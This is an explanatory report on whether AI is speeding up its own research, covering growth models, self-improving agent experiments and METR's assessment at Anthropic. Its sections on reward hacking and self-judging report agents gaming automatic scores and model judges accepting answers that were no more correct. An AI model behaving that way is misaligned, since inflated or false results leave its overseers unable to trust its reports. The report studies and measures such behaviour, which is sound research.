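These results are compatible with Davidson and Houlden's. When AI does all the research, a 1% gain in efficiency provides 1% more research labour. At 9% a point, today's models provide only about 0.56% more research effort for the same gain. The loop would strengthen as AI did more of the work, unless something else held the research back.

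### Labour, computing power and data

An elasticity measured today may fall once one input to research becomes scarce. If AI can write code but cannot judge which ideas deserve testing, human judgement will limit progress no matter how much code AI writes. A better model may also be of little use if laboratories lack the computing power to run it for long.

Experiments also need computing power. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If clever researchers can get the same information from smaller experiments, a shortage of computers will matter less. Economists have tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

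Some algorithms may also be useful only on enormous computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. As an extreme illustration, suppose capability equals computing power multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency beyond the level of computing power adds nothing. With 100 units of computing power, capability can never exceed 10,000, even with perfect algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger, and that they might find different methods if that growth stopped.

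Experts also disagree about data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better filtering and specially written training material. Filtering seems to help only once, but AI might be able to produce new training material indefinitely. Other researchers think that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

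The parts of training that AI can't improve may also cut an acceleration short. If AI learns to improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Some processes also have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. But overall progress has been far greater. By 2026, reaching the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less training.

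Research in other fields can have strongly diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied industries from farming to semiconductors and found that steady progress required more and more research effort. The exponent on existing technology was well below 1, as in Jones's model with a fixed number of researchers.

METR found sharply diminishing returns for AI agents as well. In a study published in July 2026, it asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1% gain cost about $2,500 of their labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, and more capable agents might get further. But the study shows that spending more on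 AI research can have a very different effect from having better AI researchers.

### Growth through the economy

Several of these shortages would ease if AI earned enough money. A company with better models can attract more customers and investors, buy more chips and data, and use them to build its next models. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If this loop were strong enough, AI progress could accelerate even if research on algorithms had poor returns.

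This part of the model is close to the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, in which growth spreads through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the loop through algorithms, and there is little sign so far of large effects on the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Politics can slow the economic loops further. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

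### Narrow and broad capabilities

The models so far give each system a single level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version with a narrow capability, which helps to improve AI algorithms, and a broad one, which covers the other work that people value. Only the narrow capability has to improve for the loop to continue.

AI systems learn most easily when a computer can check their answers. A computer can measure how fast a program runs or verify a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a company has chosen the right strategy. An AI system might therefore become extraordinarily good at optimising code while its judgement about people or medicine improved slowly. In a mathematical model, each further 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency could raise broad capability by a smaller percentage than the last. If these percentages shrank fast enough, progress in algorithms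 would accelerate but progress in broad capability would not.

A narrow acceleration might produce a system that is superb at engineering AI systems but is not superintelligent, because it does not surpass people in most other fields. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they also describe how a narrow one might become broad. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which could help in almost any field.

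### The time each generation takes

Even if every elasticity stayed high, ability would not necessarily grow to infinity. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so that each tiny gain immediately helps with the next, but somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, a term also used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

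If the generation time is fixed, ability can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of generations come before that date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current ability. In the continuous version of this rule, *r* is 2 and ability becomes infinite at a finite date. With one generation a year, ability instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which is faster than exponential growth but always finite.

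Ord proves that infinite growth needs two conditions. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and ability must not level off. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, so their sum has no limit. If the times shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount of ability in each generation is sufficient. Otherwise, growth stays finite however large each improvement is.

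Ord illustrates this with an example from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI programs running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

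at which point infinitely many doublings have taken place.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Years taken with no minimum | Years taken with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
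| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |

For almost four years the two versions are identical. But after exactly four years, the version with a minimum has completed only five doublings, a factor of 32. It then grows exponentially, doubling four times a year. If nothing else stopped this growth, computers after ten years would be about 540 million times faster than at the start.

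Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. Some loops are short. An AI system may take only seconds to rewrite the instructions and tools it works with, but doing this repeatedly without changing the underlying model would soon stop helping. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Davidson and Houlden examined a related problem, the need to train each new model from scratch. They assumed that the company would use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

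Ord therefore expects any explosion to go through several phases. Progress would begin at a human pace and speed up as AI took over more of the research and shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, progress would settle into exponential growth at machine speed and finally level off. He points out that a simple tenfold speed-up would already be dangerous, since it would bring ten years of progress every year.

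He also shows that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth would go to infinity, because that depends on what happens at every later level. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% could be the start of such growth, but the same pattern could also continue for ever without reaching infinity. So if AI passed the 15% threshold, that would show only that progress was accelerating at that moment, and the next shortage or slow step could still end the acceleration.

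### Where the growth could stop

Ord lists several ceilings at which a self-improving system might level off.

- Intelligence itself may have a limit, since the need for experiments, chaotic events and unwinnable games would hold back even a perfect reasoner.
- Resources are limited. Our solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
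- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people never write down.
- The first AI in the series may have some weakness that stops its successors before they reach any of the other limits.

Only the limit on intelligence itself applies to every possible mind. A system held back by silicon chips or missing data could still far exceed us, or it could stop at the level of very good human work. The equations cannot be used to predict which, because researchers have to set the limit themselves.

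### More labour or a better mind

In the equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, *A* is the efficiency of software. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, without making any of them more intelligent. Ord therefore says such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. The model may understate what would happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Ord says a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

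Even infinite efficiency might not give a machine unlimited ability in every field. A system with endless computing power might solve every problem whose answers it could check but still do badly at problems without a clear test of success.

Davidson and Houlden try to translate efficiency into ability. They use a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt about the effect of a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which can come from both more computers and better software. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of the top human experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, might end up with 30 million that think 120 times faster than a person. Each would also surpass the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical member of the same profession.

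Such a population would be superintelligent through its speed and numbers alone, and its members would be better researchers than any human. But a lead of three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one is far smaller than the gap between a human and a worm. Even at Davidson and Houlden's highest ceiling, the same conversion would give a lead of only about seven times the gap between experts. The conversion is a guess based on how people rank within a profession, so it may not hold at all for minds unlike ours.

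Explosive growth in these models therefore does not by itself imply an intelligence as far above humans as humans are above worms. The enlarged workforce would have to discover how to build a different kind of mind, and none of these equations includes that discovery.

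## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI

Experimenters can test some steps in the improvement loop directly. They give an AI system a piece of AI engineering to improve, limit its time or budget, and compare the result with the starting point or with what people have achieved. The cheapest tests leave the language model unchanged and let the system rewrite its scaffolding, the ordinary code around the model that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and how many attempts it makes.

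### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can prove such things about real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one simple coding agent, which could run commands and edit files, and repeated these steps 80 times:

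1. The program chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The copy attempts ten programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code.
4. Any copy that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

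On SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version's gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents had become better at making improvements.

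The language model stayed the same throughout, so the agents improved by using a fixed ability more effectively. Much of the improvement carried over to a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench problems with the original scaffolding and 59.5% with the evolved version. But the original scaffolding was deliberately bare, which left obvious improvements to find. One was to make several attempts at a task and pick the best, which also uses more computing power. The final agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed, and worse than the best commercial ones.

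People had also written the procedure that told each parent how to look for improvements, and the agents could not change it. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the improvement procedure itself. They tested this on tasks other than coding, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. After 100 rounds, the best agents scored 71% on new papers, compared with 63% for a system that people had designed. The first agent scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

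The *Hyperagents* experiments also tested the improvers separately from the agents they produced. The researchers took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics, stopped them from changing further, and had them build agents for the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved improvers made large gains within 50 rounds, while in a typical run the original improver never produced an agent that scored above zero. This is direct evidence that an improver can get better, although the original was very easy to beat. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and they too kept the language models fixed.

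### Putting the improved agent in charge

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave every agent the same budget for each task, so a higher score could come only from using the money better. This removed one of the doubts about the earlier experiments. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, two of the first six and five of the remaining 93. The agent's score on hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The researchers work for Weco AI, whose own product, an agent that people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

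The final agent also matched or beat the product on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any the system had used to choose rewrites. This is impressive for eight days' work, but in two more runs of the same experiment, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

However, the company's human-built agent proposed all the rewrites in these runs, so the improved agent was not used to make the next improvement. To test whether using it would strengthen the loop, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They had either an improved agent or the human-built one rewrite the same starting agent, with three runs of 50 steps for each.

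The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The original run had finished at 0.778. The improved agent approached its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. The scores may be so similar because the agents had already gained nearly everything that scaffolding could add to that language model, which again never changed.

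### Searching for better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves other programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system uses the best versions as starting points for more changes. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), AlphaEvolve's own search procedure stays fixed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, which dates from 1969. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%.

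AlphaEvolve has also helped to train the models that it runs on. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation had taken up about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. If every later discovery also saved 1%, halving the training time would take 69 discoveries. A shorter training run doesn't make the model more intelligent, although the company can use the time it saves to train the model further.

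A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. The company gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so outsiders can't tell whether those savings continued. Other researchers have built similar systems. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on something only Google has.

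### Training a small model

Improving the language model itself requires training, which costs far more than editing scaffolding. In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this affordable by having leading AI models work on a much smaller one. Each AI researcher received the untuned model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and minimal scaffolding. It had 24 hours to change both, using four AI chips and $100 worth of help from a larger model. The next table compares the average scores of the two best AI researchers over three runs with the score of a version of the small model tuned by its makers and run with ready-made scaffolding.

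| Task | At the start | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Ready-made system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | 0.4% | 24.1% | 23.6% | 29.3% |
| Working in a command-line terminal | 2.5% | 19.7% | 24.4% | 46.5% |
| Operating everyday apps | 0% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Telephone-company customer service | 0.6% | 36.1% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| Using tools and memory | 1.8% | 14.5% | 25.9% | 26.8% |

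On average across the five tasks, GPT-6 Astra closed 83% of the gap between the starting point and the ready-made system. Claude Opus 5 closed 64%, and the weakest of the five AI researchers closed 19%. Better models therefore seem to be much better at this kind of AI research.

But an AI researcher typically made about three quarters of its total gain with the first version it submitted for scoring. The first step was the largest in 25 of the 28 successful runs in which a check found no cheating. Xiao and colleagues conclude that current models can make a strong first improvement but cannot yet use feedback from an improved system to make the next one. A day is a short time to show steady progress, and the first step included the easiest gains. Still, a self-improving system needs to keep making improvements after the first, which these models struggled to do.

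Self-improvement loops usually level off quickly, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which also warns of model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they learn from the output of earlier models. The small models in CoEvoBench could learn from a larger and better one, but the most advanced model in the world has no better model to learn from. The gains can also be narrower than they first appear. According to *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), several research groups have found that scaffolding tuned on one set of tasks helps only partly with other tasks.

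### Comparisons with human researchers

Anthropic regularly asks its latest model to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Its models made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

The size of these speedups depends on how wasteful the original code was, and companies have already spent years removing waste from their most expensive programs, so the results don't show that AI could make the training of a leading model 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve, an earlier system, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, agents soon stopped making progress on code that people were already competing to speed up. Anthropic's human figure measures how quickly a person can reach a fourfold improvement, and an expert might achieve much more in several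 weeks.

AI systems have also beaten people at some research problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety. Such agents are sometimes called automated alignment researchers, after the field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. This success shows that agents can do more than speed up code, but it is weak evidence about research in which people disagree over what a good solution would be.

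In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that harder kind of research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers and let the agents decide how to answer them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out much the same.

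Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The human authors had spent a long time on the same questions, so they were well placed to notice mistakes but might have preferred their own approach. Even so, the experiment separates coding from scientific judgment, which benchmarks usually measure together. An agent can write and run all the code for a study and still choose the wrong experiments or draw conclusions that experts don't accept.

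### Easy and hard things to check

AI has made its largest measured gains on tasks where a computer can score each attempt. On these tasks, an agent can try hundreds of ideas, most of them bad, and keep whatever works. Its choice of research question can't be scored as quickly. This pattern fits the expectation that narrow capabilities will improve before broad ones.

The evidence about AI systems' judgement is thin and mixed, but there are some early signs of progress. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading AI conference, though workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

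When scoring is automatic, agents may raise the score without doing what the experimenter wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it by having agents speed up small pieces of AI code, then measuring each piece first alone and then in a real training program. Their original agent showed reward hacking in 55% of 38 tests. The rate fell to 32% for the final agent, below the 39% of the company's product, even though the system had not selected for honesty. That is encouraging, but the final agent's gains were still partly false in about a third of the tests.

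The problem gets worse when an AI system also judges the results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes one study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers did not change. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for. Anyone who looked only at those internal scores would have reported steady self-improvement.

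### Trials of developer productivity

Humans and AI still do most AI research together, so experimenters also measure how much AI speeds up human programmers. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial they had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

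The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used much weaker models than today's. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial couldn't measure how much AI helped with those tasks.

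The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today than the speed itself. They believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down, so a company's survey of its engineers is poor evidence of how much faster they have become. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported is very likely too high.

### Testing several generations

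None of these experiments measured several complete generations of self-improvement, in which a model trains a better model and that model trains a still better one without human help. In most of them the language model never changed. In CoEvoBench a small model did improve, but it did not take over as the researcher.

Studies rarely isolate even a single step of the loop. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of systems that the researchers who built them described as recursively self-improving. Only 60% evaluated the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose the changes, and only 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the whole process. Researchers claimed in 26 of the studies to have produced a better improver, but only four of those studies compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test.

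A swap test is necessary because the improver may get better from one generation to the next, while the system it works on becomes harder to improve as its easiest faults are fixed. Suppose an old improver raises a system's score by 10 points, and a new improver then raises the result by another 8. The new improver is better, despite its smaller gain, if the old one could have added only 5 points from that second starting point.

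Progress in this example is still slowing down, from 10 points to 8. For progress to speed up, each new improver would have to be enough better than the last to more than make up for the harder task. A single swap test can't show whether this will keep happening. But it only requires judging which of two improvers produced the better system, which avoids the problem of choosing a scale.

A convincing experiment would repeat the swap test over several generations of trained models. It might work as follows:

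1. A model designs and trains its successor with a fixed amount of computing power and no help from people.
2. The successor trains the next model with the same resources. Starting from the same point, the older model also tries to train a better one.
3. Independent testers compare the results on hidden tasks, including some that have nothing to do with AI research.
4. The new model takes over, and the experimenters repeat the process for at least three generations.
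5. They run the whole sequence several times to make sure that the result wasn't luck.

With three generations and three repeats, this would take nine training runs for the main sequences and six for the comparisons. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. At that rate, each sequence would last at least nine months, and the whole experiment would need enough computing power to train 15 leading models. Srikanth and colleagues could not run enough repeats to get a conclusive result from their ignition test, even though they left the agents' language models unchanged.

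Using small models would make the experiment much cheaper, but a model cheap enough to train 15 times is probably not capable enough to do the research. One compromise would be to start with a capable model and let it repeatedly adjust its own training without starting from scratch. This would test whether a model can use one improvement to make the next, although it might miss gains that require a completely new design.

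## What is observed inside AI laboratories

An experiment can isolate one step of the improvement loop, but in an AI company, people, models and computers all contribute to the next model at once. Outsiders usually learn only what the company chooses to publish. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. That examination has produced the best independent evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

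### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark results, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). They did not try the unreleased models themselves, so they relied on Anthropic's own test results for those.

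METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any information that was not already public. According to METR, it removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

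Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also says the details are commercially sensitive. His safety argument is reasonable, but without the details, readers have to take METR's word on some of its most important conclusions.

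### About twice the earlier pace

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The next table gives the result alongside the other estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
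| The same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of METR's team | about twice |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The estimate depends heavily on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 document because METR added data from new unreleased models.

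The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out, for example, uncertainty about how the difficulty of the test problems is spread. If the hardest problems are further apart in difficulty than the analysis assumes, a model that has just begun to solve them has improved by more than its score indicates. Other assumptions about difficulty produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. As in Ord's chess example, the apparent speed of progress depends on the scale.

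METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the trend for Anthropic alone may be more reliable.

Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not surprise them. METR offered this range as a judgement, with no probability attached, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents it as a confidence interval.

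The finding is somewhat more credible because it went against expectations. Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose guess Davidson and Houlden used to convert efficiency into ability, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What the public trends add

Public data show an earlier speed-up more clearly than the recent one. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress against a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Progress had sped up on three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematical ability. The best fit had separate trends for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In that fit, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models, although several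 other curves fitted nearly as well.

But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, so much of this acceleration was already part of the pace METR used for comparison. Since then, the best public ECI score has risen by roughly 15 points a year, and was still close to that trend in September 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see an otherwise steady rate with one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. If he is right, outsiders cannot yet see most of the recent acceleration for themselves.

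Time horizons have also grown faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. This means they now double in under four months instead of seven or eight.

The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Companies had been devoting a growing share of their computing power to this training, but that share can't grow forever, so the post predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. Later measurements can't easily show whether it has, because METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that length.

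### Why computing power does not explain it

Training a model with more computing power usually makes it better. The older trend already included the usual yearly growth in training compute, so compute could explain a speed-up only if it had grown faster than before. METR saw Anthropic's records of the compute used in each area of training and is confident that faster growth was not the cause.

Outsiders could only guess at this before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that the model had scored so well because Anthropic had made it unusually large. If so, the jump might have been temporary, and later models might return to the slower trend. The post reported finding no reliable figures for the compute used for recent models.

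A rough calculation shows how much other causes would have to explain. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year. At the 6.5 ECI points for each factor of *e* that Cunningham and colleagues used, each would have added

6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 points a year,

or about 14 points together, which is close to the public trend. At 1.9 times that pace, the score would rise by about 27 points a year. If compute still added only 7, everything else would have to add 20, nearly three times as much as before. Algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 22-fold a year instead of threefold. These figures are only illustrative, because the AECI is not identical to the public index, and better training data may count as better algorithms.

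uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, gives the team's own reasons for finding such an acceleration surprising. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so speeding it up substantially would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. METR thinks that this is now mostly AI labour.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

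METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The benchmark estimate puts Anthropic's pace at about 1.9 times its old pace. Taken literally, METR's guess means that AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and that without AI Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old pace.

This guess is much less certain than the finding about compute. It relies partly on interviews and surveys, which METR says are hard to interpret. Brinsa describes one researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR used some evidence that readers cannot see.

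AI's share also seems to have changed over time. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and Anthropic credited human research with the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities. If AI's share has since risen to 80%, the feedback has strengthened considerably in a year, but METR's estimates are too rough to measure that change.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's productivity is different from the company's progress.

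Even an accurate answer of 12 would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast, because experiments and training runs still take time. If waiting for them takes up 45% of the time needed to produce a better model, making the rest 12 times faster cuts the total time to

0.45 + 0.55/12 = 0.50

of what it was, which doubles the pace.

People also report larger gains in speed than in the value of what they produce. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but typical estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. Programmers who can finish minor tasks quickly may do more of them, and these tasks may be worth less than the work they did before.

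### What the companies report about themselves

Companies publish measures of their own automation, and some of these are more dramatic than METR's estimate. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic also says Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks that month, up 50 percentage points in six months. No outside auditor has checked these figures, and Anthropic published them just after filing to sell shares to the public.

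Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and finds that a researcher's total output would more than double in every economic model he tries. For a simple illustration, suppose that each 1% more code produces a third of a per cent more research. Eight times as much code then gives

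8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2 times as much research.

If useful code really increased only fourfold, research would rise by a factor of about 1.6. So the result depends on an assumption about code quality that Anthropic itself doubts. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

The fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported for Mythos Preview is even harder to believe if it covers all their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such a gain is very unlikely. The model would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without AI and without getting tired. Meetings, writing and thinking would have to go four times as fast, as well as coding.

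A more direct measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. But Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the trend partly depends on how an AI system rates its own contribution. The remaining 74% may also include the decisions that matter most, such as which ideas to test on the largest computers.

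OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Such an intern could save a researcher a lot of time, but the researcher would still have to choose the problem and notice when the work went wrong.

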